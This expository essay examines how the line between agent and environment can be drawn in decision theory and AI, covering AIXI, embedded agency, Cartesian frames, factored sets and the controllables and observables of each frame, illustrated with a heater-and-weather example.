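# Agency as a Choice of How to Divide the World into Agent and Environment

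## The assumed line between agent and environment

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. Its environment is everything outside it that its actions affect or that affects how those actions turn out. Most formal models start with the line between the two already drawn. The modeller specifies what belongs to the agent, then uses mathematics to work out what the agent should do. On another view, the line is a choice, because the same world can be divided into agent and environment in many ways, and a thing counts as an agent only relative to one of those divisions.

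### The standard loop and AIXI

The usual picture of agent and environment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, $S_t$, and selects an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and a new state, $S_{t+1}$. A whole run is a sequence $S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, \dots$, and nothing else passes between agent and environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, still presents this loop as the central picture of the field.

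AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, is the purest case of this assumed line. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, and the environment writes observations and rewards on another. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

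AIXI starts without knowing which environment it faces, so its calculation runs over every program that could be one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice of action at step $k$, with $m$ the last step, as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

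$U$ is a universal computer, and the last sum, on the right, covers every program $q$ that turns the given actions into exactly the given observations and rewards. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore has a weight of about one thousandth and a 20-bit program about one millionth, so simple environments count for more. The bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. The sums that alternate with maxima average over what the environment might send back, and the maxima select the best action at each later step.

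AIXI is the pure case of an assumed line between agent and environment. Its actions respond to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule that turns past observations into actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

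The tapes alone, though, do not determine which machine is the agent. Hutter notes that the two machines are symmetric, since each reads what the other writes and the definitions still hold if their names are swapped. Reward breaks the symmetry, which Hutter justifies by saying that humans will eventually be the environment and want to dictate to the machine what is good, not the other way round. So even in the model with the sharpest line between agent and environment, the label "agent" depends partly on the modeller's decision.

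### The embedded agency objection

Demski and Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the theory of AI safety, use two characters to explain what AIXI leaves out. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

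That last difference matters most here. Alexei and his game are different sorts of thing, and that difference settles where the line between them falls. But the atoms in Emmy's head obey the same equations as the atoms in her chair, and those equations contain no term for agents. A complete physical description of the room would therefore give the position of every particle without marking where Emmy stops.

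Two things can be made of the same material and still have a boundary between them, as an ice cube and the water around it do. Shared material means only that we can't find the line between agent and environment by looking at what they are made of. The line might still show up in structure, either in which parts influence which or in which descriptions predict best. Whether it does has to be tested.

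The assumed line fails in ordinary situations. Hutter already noted that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stop and receive no further reward, without having had enough time to learn to avoid this. In the agent-environment loop, the battery is most naturally part of the environment, yet the agent stops working when it runs flat. Other agents cause a different failure. AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry out its calculation exactly, but it considers only environments that a program can at least approximate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the surroundings may contain a second AIXI, the true environment can fall outside the set that the first one considers, and guarantees that assume it lies inside no longer apply.

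When an agent has copies, what it should do can depend on where the line is drawn. Suppose two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences. Demski and Garrabrant point out that one robot controls either its own action or the actions of both, depending on how one draws the boundary around "yourself". If the two robots play a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A robot will defect if it counts only its own move as its choice, but will cooperate if it counts the pair's moves as one choice.

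The line is hard to remove because it supplies structure that a theory must then get some other way. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that predicts actions and observations together, as one sequence generated by one set of rules. They tested it on a very simple environment, which returns each action as the next reward. For some action sequences, chosen by an adversary, the predictor never becomes reliably certain of that rule. They do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence, and a standard adjustment to the probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments. Orseau and Ring go further and treat the agent as just a collection of bits on the environment's own tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can teach us anything useful about intelligence.

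### Drawing the line in more than one place

Rohin Shah, summarising the formalism of Cartesian frames in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2020), observes that in a football match one can treat a team as the agent, with the pitch and the opposing side as the environment. One can equally treat a single player as the agent, and then that player's teammates become part of the environment. The match is the same in both cases, but different events count as choices and as circumstances. A coach may have good reason to treat the team as the agent, and a midfielder may have good reason to treat the single player as the agent.

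The edge of a person's body doesn't fix the boundary between agent and environment either. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can be part of how the person acts and observes, or it can be another object in the world. Someone using the stick to feel their way along a dark corridor senses the wall at its far end, while someone whittling it senses the stick itself.

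In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) usually draw the boundary inside the body, so that a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles and skeleton belong to the environment. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it, so the boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. The rule is sensible, but it cannot be applied until someone has said what the agent is. An exercise in the same chapter illustrates the difficulty. A driver's actions might be movements of the wheel and pedals, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. Sutton and Barto ask the student whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether it is "a free choice".

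*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers learning systems that process their input before learning from it. An engineer can count this processing step as part of the agent or part of the environment. The choice doesn't change the problem, but it changes the value function, which gives the total reward to expect from each state, and it can change the performance guarantee that the same proof yields. The paper analyzes one common algorithm in a way that gives the same result wherever the engineer draws the boundary.

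### Possible worlds and levels of detail

Comparing different ways to divide agent from environment requires a description of the situation that doesn't already assume a division. Possible worlds provide this description, where each possible world is one complete way things could turn out, at a stated level of detail.

Take a room on a cold evening, with an electric heater and a window. The heater is on or off all evening, and the window is open or shut. With the heater off and the window shut, the room settles at 14 °C; the heater adds 8 degrees and an open window takes away 6. At this level of detail there are four possible worlds:

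| Heater | Window | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| on | shut | 22 °C |
| on | open | 16 °C |
| off | shut | 14 °C |
| off | open | 8 °C |

"Complete" here means complete at that level. Adding one independent yes-or-no fact, such as whether the resident is at home, turns the four worlds into eight. Someone who cares only whether the room reaches 15 °C can merge the four into two, warm and cold. A description that merges possible worlds in this way is called coarse. People often change level without mentioning it, for example when they talk about what a company did and then about what one of its employees did.

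The level of detail also limits where the line between agent and environment can go. Suppose the heater contains a thermostat, a switch that responds to temperature. The table has no separate entry for the switch, so no division of these four worlds can put the thermostat on one side and the heating element on the other. Considering that division would require a more detailed list of worlds.

### Three claims that people run together

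The statement that agency depends on how one divides the world can mean any of three things:

1. A world admits many divisions into agent and environment.
2. Whether something is an agent is relative to a division.
3. The choice of division is arbitrary.

The heater example proves mathematically that a world can be divided into agent and environment in many ways. The heater can be the agent, with the options "on" and "off", and the window can be the environment. These roles can also be swapped. If the agent includes both, it has four options and its environment has only one possible state. In each case, one agent option and one environment state together determine exactly one row of the table. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) builds a general theory on this observation, with each division written as a matrix.

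The result is so easy to get that it shows very little about agents. Shah illustrates the formalism by treating the Earth's atmosphere as an "agent" whose options are to trap sunlight or not. Shah chose this example because nobody should model the atmosphere that way, yet a division with the atmosphere on the agent's side still exists.

The fact that a system can be divided into agent and environment in many ways doesn't show that agency is relative to the division, which is a stronger claim. A surveyor can split a coast into districts in endless ways without changing whether a piece of land is an island, and being an agent might be similar. To show that agency is relative, one has to argue that whether the same system counts as an agent changes as the line moves, and that no line is better than the rest. On a weaker reading, the claim is only that one must say what "it" refers to before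 asking whether it is an agent, which hardly anyone would dispute. Garrabrant hopes to separate features of agency that stay the same when the description changes from those that depend strongly on where the line is drawn. If some do stay the same, agency is only partly relative.

Something can be relative without being arbitrary. The distance to a town depends on where one measures from, and a driver about to leave home has a good reason to measure from home. Sutton and Barto take a similar view of agents, in which the boundary can sit in different places for different purposes, and choosing the states, actions and rewards of a particular task settles where it sits. Abel and colleagues go further and say that agency depends on "arbitrary commitments", which would make it both relative and arbitrary. These positions differ over whether anything firmer than preference favours one division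 over another. A purpose, a gain in prediction or an experimental result could each count as something firmer.

### Locating the agent in a given system

To locate the agent in a system, one can begin by listing the possible divisions in enough detail to tell them apart. For the room there are at least four. The agent might be the thermostat alone, with the heating element outside it. It might be the whole heater, or the resident with the heater as a tool, rather like Bohr's stick. It might also be the resident, heater and window together, with the weather as the environment.

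The next step is to test what each candidate can bring about whatever the rest of the world does, and what its behaviour can depend on. Further tests are whether a description in terms of goals predicts that behaviour better than a plain switching rule, and what happens to the behaviour when an experimenter changes the consequences of the candidate's actions. Some candidates may fail all of these tests. Several may pass, and then the answer has to name them and state what further purpose or assumption would pick one. The same procedure works on other people's answers. Nobody can check the claim "The heater is an agent" until the speaker specifies whether the thermostat, the heating element or the hand on the dial falls inside the line.

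## Writing one world as several agent–environment divisions

Two people can agree that the heater is the agent and the weather is its environment, and still mean different things. One may mean a heater with a manual switch, which someone sets to on or off without looking outside. The other may mean a heater with a thermostat, which can be on when it is cold and off when it is mild. To compare their claims, we have to write down what each agent could do, what could happen around it, and which world results from each combination. A Cartesian frame is a table of these three things.

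### What a Cartesian frame contains

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set of possible worlds $W$ as

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

$A$ is the set of the agent's options and $E$ is the set of states the environment can be in. The dot is a function that maps an option $a$ and a state $e$ to the resulting world, $a \cdot e$. If both sets are finite, the frame is a matrix with options as rows, environment states as columns and worlds as entries. Decision theorists have long used matrices like this. Each frame is Cartesian in the same sense as AIXI. Mathematicians had already studied the same objects under the name Chu spaces.

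An option can be a single act, such as pressing a button, or a rule that the agent follows for a year. For this reason, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* avoids the words "action" and "output" and describes the rows as possible ways the agent can choose to be. A frame also has no built-in notion of time, so its rows and columns can represent a moment or a long process.

The function assigns exactly one world to each combination of an option and an environment state. The modeller is otherwise free to choose the assignments, so a world may result from several combinations, from one, or from none.

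The rule against blank cells builds free choice into the model, because every column remains possible whichever row the agent takes. Garrabrant and his co-authors start from this freedom and don't try to derive it from anything more basic. They note that it fits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that is within the agent's power to make true if he pleases.

That is a large assumption for a heater. A simple mechanical thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a circuit. Once installed, it has one response to cold and one to warmth. A frame may give it four options, but this particular device will never take three of them. They are in the matrix only because the modeller thinks someone could have wired or set it differently. So nobody can use a frame to find out whether a thing has choices, because the modeller has to decide that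 first.

A frame also contains no goals, and it doesn't mark which row the agent will take. Giving each world a score for the agent adds goals and turns the frame into an ordinary decision problem. Adding a second set of scores for the environment turns it into a game between two players. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild leave for future work the addition of probabilities, without which a frame can't express a claim such as "this agent picks the option with the highest expected score".

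### Six frames over four worlds

Take the heated room again, but keep the window shut and let the weather vary. The day is cold or mild, and the heater is on or off all day. This gives four possible worlds:

| World | Day | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | cold | on |
| $c_0$ | cold | off |
| $m_1$ | mild | on |
| $m_0$ | mild | off |

In the first two frames the heater is the agent and the weather is the environment.

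$$
\text{Switch} = \begin{array}{l|cc} & \text{cold} & \text{mild} \\ \hline \text{on} & c_1 & m_1 \\ \text{off} & c_0 & m_0 \end{array}
\qquad\qquad
\text{Thermostat} = \begin{array}{l|cc} & \text{cold} & \text{mild} \\ \hline \text{on} & c_1 & m_1 \\ \text{off} & c_0 & m_0 \\ \text{on if cold} & c_1 & m_0 \\ \text{on if mild} & c_0 & m_1 \end{array}
$$

The physical boundary is the same in both frames, with the heater on one side and the weather on the other. They differ only in what counts as an option. The switch has two options, on and off. Each of the thermostat's options specifies on or off for cold days and on or off for mild days, so it has 2 × 2 = 4. With ten kinds of day, it would have $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Identifying a box on the wall as the agent therefore doesn't determine a frame.

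The lecture slides *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) use an example with the same structure. The weather is rainy or sunny, and a person carries an umbrella or doesn't. If the person decides without knowing the weather, the matrix has two rows and matches the one for the switch. If the person knows the weather before deciding, the matrix has two more rows, "umbrella if and only if it rains" and "umbrella if and only if it is sunny", and matches the one for the thermostat.

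Either pair of the thermostat's four options can be treated as basic. If "on" and "off" are basic, the other two rows are combinations of them. But some controllers have a selector for heating or cooling, which decides whether the output is on when it is cold or on when it is warm. For someone using that selector, "match the cold" and "do the opposite" are the basic options, and keeping the output always on would need a complicated rule. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* makes this point about the umbrella and gives neither reading priority. The matrix is the same under both readings because the order of the rows has no meaning.

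In the next two frames the weather is the agent and the heater is the environment.

$$
\text{Weather} = \begin{array}{l|cc} & \text{on} & \text{off} \\ \hline \text{cold} & c_1 & c_0 \\ \text{mild} & m_1 & m_0 \end{array}
\qquad\qquad
\text{Reactive weather} = \begin{array}{l|cc} & \text{on} & \text{off} \\ \hline \text{cold} & c_1 & c_0 \\ \text{mild} & m_1 & m_0 \\ \text{cold if on} & c_1 & m_0 \\ \text{mild if on} & m_1 & c_0 \end{array}
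$$

Reactive weather is physically unrealistic, since a heater in one room doesn't change the temperature outdoors. A frame that includes it is still valid, because the definition doesn't require options to be physically possible.

The absurd frame is useful because it overlaps with a sensible one. Suppose a year-long log shows the heater on every cold day and off every mild day. The log contains only the worlds $c_1$ and $m_0$, which make up both the "on if cold" row of the thermostat and the "cold if on" row of the reactive weather. It therefore fits a heater that follows the weather and weather that follows the heater equally well. We know that the heater follows the weather from physics and from what happens when someone unplugs a heater, but the log contains neither.

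The last two frames put everything on one side.

$$
\text{Everything} = \begin{array}{l|c} & \text{(only state)} \\ \hline \text{1st option} & c_1 \\ \text{2nd option} & c_0 \\ \text{3rd option} & m_1 \\ \text{4th option} & m_0 \end{array}
\qquad\qquad
\text{Bystander} = \begin{array}{l|cccc} & \text{1st} & \text{2nd} & \text{3rd} & \text{4th} \\ \hline \text{only option} & c_1 & c_0 & m_1 & m_0 \end{array}
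$$

In the first of these, the agent includes both the heater and the weather, and its choice alone determines which world results. In the second, the agent has only one option, so the environment determines which world results, as it does for a person who watches the room through a window and can't touch anything. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also gives both extremes for the umbrella example.

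### Swapping agent and environment

The weather frame is the switch frame with its rows and columns exchanged. This operation is transposition, and every frame has a transpose:

$$C^* = (E, A, \star), \qquad e \star a = a \cdot e$$

Transposing a frame swaps its options and environment states, while each combination still gives the same world. Transposing twice restores the original frame. "Everything" and "bystander" are also transposes of each other.

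The transposes of the thermostat and reactive weather frames are not among the original six. The transposed thermostat has two rows, cold and mild, and four columns, one for each rule the heater might follow. The weather is now the agent and can't respond to anything, while the heater is the environment and can respond to the weather. In the reactive weather frame, the weather responds to the heater instead. Adding the two transposes to the original six gives at least eight different frames for the four worlds.

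Hutter's two Turing machines had a similar symmetry, which reward broke. A frame has no reward or anything else to break the symmetry. Swapping the labels turns any theorem about agents in this framework into a theorem about environments. If an object is the environment in a frame, it is the agent in the transpose, so a frame with the weather as its agent is no more evidence of agency than Shah's frame for the atmosphere.

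### Removing duplicate rows and columns

Some differences between frames are only differences in bookkeeping. Suppose the resident can turn the heater on at the wall or from a phone. A modeller might give the switch three rows: "on at the wall", "on by phone" and "off". The four worlds don't distinguish how the heater came on, so the first two rows both contain $c_1$ and $m_1$. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild count two rows as equivalent when

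$$a_0 \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e \quad \text{for every } e \in E$$

and they merge such rows into one. They do the same with identical columns. The result has no duplicates, and they treat two frames as representing the same situation if, after this step, the only remaining difference is in the names of the rows and columns.

*Biextensional Equivalence*, a later part of the series that begins with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, adds that deleting duplicate rows first or duplicate columns first gives the same result. This is because two rows that differ must differ in some column, and deleting duplicates of that column leaves one copy in which they still differ.

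Removing duplicates can show that a supposed agent has no influence on the listed worlds. Suppose the wire behind the lever on the wall is cut, and something else turns the heater on and off. A modeller who takes the lever as the agent might write two options, up and down, and four environment states, one for each world. Both rows then read $c_1, c_0, m_1, m_0$, so they merge and the frame becomes the bystander. If the list of worlds included the lever's position, there would be eight worlds and the two rows would differ.

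None of the six heater frames has duplicates, and renaming the rows and columns never makes two of them the same. The switch and weather frames are the closest pair, since each is a two-by-two matrix containing each world once. But one row of the switch frame contains both worlds with the heater on, while each row of the weather frame contains one world with the heater on and one with it off.

### Counting the ways to split the worlds into independent facts

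One way to count the divisions is to count the ways of describing the four worlds by separate facts. The questions "Is the day cold?" and "Is the heater on?" give one such description, because every pair of answers is possible and each pair picks out one world.

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) turns this into a definition. A partition of a set of worlds sorts them into groups, called parts, so that each world is in exactly one part. You can think of a partition as a question, with one part for each answer. A factorization is a set of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that picking one part from each always leaves exactly one world. (For a set with a single world, the factorization is empty.) In the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan gives the example of points on a plane. Any answer to "What is the horizontal coordinate?"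 combined with any answer to "What is the vertical coordinate?" identifies exactly one point.

For the four heater worlds, the numbers of answers must multiply to four, so there is either one question with four answers or two questions with two answers each. The single question is "Which world is it?", and Garrabrant calls the resulting factorization trivial.

With two questions, each answer must leave two worlds, so that the other question can decide between them. There are only three ways to sort four worlds into two pairs:

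- by day: $\{c_1, c_0\}$ and $\{m_1, m_0\}$;
- by heater: $\{c_1, m_1\}$ and $\{c_0, m_0\}$;
- by match: $\{c_1, m_0\}$ and $\{c_0, m_1\}$.

"Match" means that the heater is on when it is cold or off when it is mild. The answers to any two of these questions identify the world. For instance, if the day is cold and there is a match, the heater must be on. So there are three non-trivial factorizations: day with heater, day with match, and heater with match. With the trivial one, there are four.

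The same number comes from a calculation that works for larger sets. One can place four worlds in a two-by-two grid in $4! = 24$ ways. Swapping the two rows, swapping the two columns, or exchanging rows with columns leaves the factorization unchanged, and each of these makes the 24 too large by a factor of two:

$$\frac{4!}{2! \cdot 2! \cdot 2!} = 3$$

Garrabrant (2021), in *The number of factorizations of an n-element set*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives the general rule. Suppose a factorization of $n$ worlds has $b_1$ questions with $a_1$ answers each, $b_2$ questions with $a_2$ answers each, and so on. The number of factorizations of that shape is

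$$\frac{n!}{\prod_j (a_j!)^{b_j} \, b_j!}$$

and the total is the sum over every way of writing $n$ as a product. Six worlds have one trivial factorization and $6!/(2! \cdot 3!) = 60$ with a two-answer and a three-answer question, which makes 61. Eight worlds have one trivial factorization, 840 that combine a two-answer with a four-answer question, and another 840 with three two-answer questions, which makes 1,681. Adding a single yes-or-no fact to the heater example, such as whether the resident is at home, therefore raises the number from 4 to 1,681. A second such fact gives sixteen worlds and about 182 billion factorizations.

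The number of factorizations doesn't rise steadily with the number of worlds, though. A list of five worlds has only the trivial factorization because five is prime, and the same is true of seven or twenty-three. Adding a world can therefore eliminate every nontrivial factorization. That is a strange property for a measure of how many ways there are to look at a room, and a reason to treat these counts as facts about lists of worlds rather than about rooms.

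### Why some factorizations fit the evidence better

A large number of possible factorizations doesn't make them all equally good. Garrabrant's work on factored sets aims to infer which facts come first from statistics, and the questions in a factorization play the part of independent sources of variation. Take 100 days on which someone sets the heater without regard to the weather:

| | Heater on | Heater off |
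|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 18 | 12 |
| Mild day | 42 | 28 |

The heater was on for 60% of the cold days and 60% of the mild ones, so day and heater are independent. Day and match are dependent, because the heater matched the weather on 46% of all 100 days (18 cold and 28 mild) but on 60% of the 30 cold days. Heater and match are also dependent. These figures favour the factorization into day and heater.

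Now install a thermostat that turns the heater on when it is cold and off when it is mild, and that works correctly on nine days out of ten:

| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 27 | 3 |
| Mild day | 7 | 63 |

Day and heater are now strongly related, but the match rate is 90% on both cold and mild days. On these figures, day and match are the better pair of variables, because the state of the heater now follows from two more basic facts, the weather and whether the thermostat worked. Garrabrant makes the same point with a symbol that is 0 or 1 and blue or green. We can define an odd concept that covers "blue and 0" or "green and 1", but if number and colour vary independently, they are more primitive and the odd concept is derived from them.

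This method fails in one case, when all four worlds occur equally often. Any two of the three questions are then independent, so the frequencies don't favour any pair. Garrabrant concedes that the theory has no reasonable way to handle that distribution. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) defines a stricter kind of independence that follows from the factorization itself. It proves that two variables have this independence exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that fits the factorization. This excludes independence that appears only because the numbers happen to be equal, but someone with a single table of equal counts still can't tell which factorization produced it.

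Even where the statistics favour one factorization, they don't determine which part is the agent. The factorization into day and heater fits the first table, but the switch frame and the weather frame both use those same two facts.

### Why the number of frames has no limit

There are four factorizations of the heater worlds, but infinitely many frames over them. Even two worlds are enough. Let $w_1$ be the world in which the heater is on and $w_0$ the world in which it is off, and suppose the heater has a keypad lock with $n$ possible codes. The resident enters one code, the factory has set one code, and the heater comes on only if they are the same. With three codes the frame is

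$$
\begin{array}{l|ccc} & \text{set to 1} & \text{set to 2} & \text{set to 3} \\ \hline \text{enter 1} & w_1 & w_0 & w_0 \\ \text{enter 2} & w_0 & w_1 & w_0 \\ \text{enter 3} & w_0 & w_0 & w_1 \end{array}
$$

For any larger $n$, the pattern continues with $w_1$ on the diagonal and $w_0$ everywhere else. Each row has its only $w_1$ in a different column, so no two rows or columns are the same and there are no duplicates to remove. A lock with ten codes and a lock with a thousand therefore give different frames over the same two worlds, and there is one such frame for every whole number from two upwards. The definition allows arbitrarily many rows and columns, even infinitely many. By contrast, a set of two worlds has exactly one factorization.

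The main difference between a frame and a factorization is that a frame can include detail that its worlds leave out, such as the lock's codes. A factorization splits the worlds themselves, so each combination of answers corresponds to a different world. A frame instead splits the cells of a matrix into rows and columns and assigns a world to each cell, so many cells can share a world. The thousand-code lock has a million cells but only two worlds.

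The thermostat is a smaller example of the same thing. Its matrix has eight cells for four worlds, and $c_1$ appears in both the "on" row and the "on if cold" row. On a cold day these two options produce the same world. They differ only in what would have happened on a mild day, which the list of worlds doesn't include. This is why no factorization of the four worlds corresponds to the thermostat, even though its behaviour is easy to describe. Representing it would require a factorization of the eight cells, together with a rule that assigns a world to each cell.

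A frame can also exist when the set of worlds has no non-trivial factorization. Garrabrant's slides add a meteor to the umbrella example. It strikes before the person is born, so there is a fifth world in which the question of the umbrella never arises. The five worlds have no such factorization, but the frame just gains a third column with the meteor world in all four rows.

The other difference is that a frame specifies which part is the agent. Garrabrant describes a factored set with two factors and a map to the worlds as, in effect, a Cartesian frame without the information about which factor is the agent. The heater worlds have three non-trivial factorizations, and each yields two frames, depending on which question supplies the rows. The trivial factorization yields two more, "everything" and "bystander", for a total of eight frames in which each world appears exactly once. The other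 six are the switch frame, the weather frame, and four frames that use match as one of their two facts.

Garrabrant is willing to leave the label missing for now. In the interview with Filan, he says part of his aim is to avoid having to choose what counts as an agent, so that the definitions also apply to partitions nobody would call agents. He adds that factored sets have left him somewhat more confused than before about how to define an agent.

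## Comparing divisions by what the agent controls and observes

Four worlds admit infinitely many frames, so choosing among them requires a basis for comparison. One natural basis is what the agent in each frame can bring about and what its choices can depend on. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines these exactly as controllables and observables, which replace the usual outputs and inputs of an agent and can be determined from the matrix.

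The definitions apply to properties of the world, where a property is a set of possible worlds. "The heater is on" is the set $\{c_1, m_1\}$, and "the day is cold" is $\{c_1, c_0\}$. A set of four worlds has $2^4 = 16$ subsets, so there are 16 properties to check. They include the empty set (a property no world has) and the full set (a property every world has).

### What the agent can control

An agent can ensure a property $S$ if one of its options makes $S$ true whatever the environment does. It can prevent $S$ if one of its options makes $S$ false whatever the environment does. A property is controllable if the agent can do both:

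$$
\begin{aligned}
S \text{ ensurable:} &\quad \text{some } a \text{ has } a \cdot e \in S \text{ for every } e \\
S \text{ preventable:} &\quad \text{some } a \text{ has } a \cdot e \notin S \text{ for every } e
\end{aligned}
$$

A property is ensurable if at least one whole row of the matrix lies inside it, and preventable if at least one whole row lies outside it. In the switch frame, the "on" row contains $c_1$ and $m_1$, so it lies inside "the heater is on", and the "off" row lies outside it. The switch therefore controls whether the heater is on. It can neither ensure nor prevent a cold day, because each row contains one cold world and one mild one.

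An agent that can ensure a property can also ensure anything that follows from it. By turning the heater on, the switch ensures "the heater is on or the day is mild". But it can't prevent that weaker property, because the property is true on any mild day. This is why the switch can ensure seven properties but controls only two of them.

### What the agent can observe

A property $S$ is observable if, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, the agent also has the option "$a_0$ if $S$ holds, otherwise $a_1$". More exactly, there must be an option $a$ such that, for every $e$,

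$$
a \cdot e = \begin{cases} a_0 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \in S \\ a_1 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \notin S \end{cases}
$$

The definition doesn't mention sensors. To observe something, in this sense, is to be able to make one's choice depend on it.

The thermostat observes whether the day is cold, because for any two of its options, the matrix also contains an option that matches the first on cold days and the second on mild days. For "on" and "off", that option is "on if cold", and for the opposite order it is "on if mild". All 16 ordered pairs work because the four rows contain every combination of an entry for cold days with an entry for mild days. The switch has neither conditional row, so it doesn't observe the weather.

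Shah points out in the *Alignment Newsletter* that this criterion is black-or-white, since one missing conditional policy makes a property unobservable. Many ordinary heaters have settings for "on", "off" and "automatic" (on if cold), but none for "on if mild". Under the definition, such a heater doesn't observe the weather, however well its automatic setting works. It controls and observes exactly the same things as the plain switch.

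Adding an option can never reduce what an agent can ensure or prevent, but it can reduce what the agent observes. Suppose a heater has jammed and can only be on. Combining its one option with itself gives the same option, so all 16 properties count as observable. Adding "off" reduces the number to 2, and adding both conditional rules raises it to 4.

### The thermostat in full

The thermostat's four rows are $\{c_1, m_1\}$, $\{c_0, m_0\}$, $\{c_1, m_0\}$ and $\{c_0, m_1\}$. Checking all 16 properties against them gives this table:

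| Property | How many | Ensurable | Preventable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| a single world | 4 | no | yes | no |
| heater on; heater off; match; mismatch | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| day cold; day mild | 2 | no | no | yes |
| any three worlds | 4 | yes | no | no |
| full set | 1 | yes | no | yes |

No single world is ensurable, because every row contains two worlds. Any set of three worlds is ensurable because it contains a whole row, but it is not preventable because no row fits into the one remaining world. Four of the six pairs are rows whose complements are also rows, so these four are the controllable properties. They include "match", which the thermostat ensures with "on if cold" and prevents with "on if mild". The other two pairs, cold and mild, are neither ensurable nor preventable, because every row contains one cold world and one mild world.

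So the thermostat controls four properties, observes four, and neither controls nor observes the other eight. These counts match Garrabrant's slides, which list the same sets for a person who knows the weather before deciding about an umbrella.

### All six divisions

The same check on each of the six frames gives:

| Agent | Controls | Observes (besides the empty and full sets) | Number controllable | Number observable |
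|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | on, off | nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Thermostat | on, off, match, mismatch | cold, mild | 4 | 4 |
| Weather | cold, mild | nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Reactive weather | cold, mild, match, mismatch | on, off | 4 | 4 |
| Everything | all but the empty and full sets | nothing | 14 | 2 |
| Bystander | nothing | everything | 0 | 16 |

In the last two rows, the all-powerful agent observes nothing and the powerless bystander observes everything, the reverse of what one would expect. The bystander has only one option, so both branches of any conditional policy are the same for it, and it satisfies the policy trivially. It "observes" everything only in the sense that no fact could change what it does.

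### Why no property is both controllable and observable

No frame in the table has a property in both columns. Garrabrant proves that this holds for every frame whose environment has at least one state.

First, if $S$ is observable, every column of the matrix lies either entirely inside $S$ or entirely outside it. Suppose some column $e$ were mixed, so that $a_0 \cdot e$ is in $S$ and $a_1 \cdot e$ is not. Since $S$ is observable, the agent must have an option $a$ that acts as $a_1$ if $S$ holds and as $a_0$ otherwise. If $a \cdot e$ is in $S$, then it equals $a_1 \cdot e$, which is outside $S$. If $a \cdot e$ is outside $S$, then it equals $a_0 \cdot e$, which is in $S$. Both cases are contradictory, so no column is mixed.

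Second, if $S$ is controllable, one row lies entirely inside $S$ and another lies entirely outside it. Those two rows cross every column, so every column is mixed. A property that was both controllable and observable would need every column to be both mixed and unmixed, which is impossible unless the matrix has no columns.

For the heater, the impossible option is "off if the heater is on, otherwise on". No wiring can implement it, because obeying it makes its own condition false. The first step can also quickly rule out an observable, but it can't confirm one. For example, each column of the switch frame is entirely cold or entirely mild, yet the switch can't observe the weather.

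A real thermostat can both sense and change a room's temperature without contradicting the theorem, because the temperature it observes at six o'clock and the temperature it controls at seven are different properties. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes this as a hint of time in a structure that doesn't explicitly represent it, since whatever an agent observes has to come before whatever it controls. In Shah's chess example, Alice can't observe Bob's first move over the whole game, because she moves first. Once she has made that move, her remaining choices can depend on his.

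### Why the counts do not pick a division

Neither count is a good way to choose the best division, because ranking by control puts "everything" first and ranking by observation puts the bystander first. Adding the two counts doesn't help, because these two extremes then tie at 16, the maximum the theorem allows.

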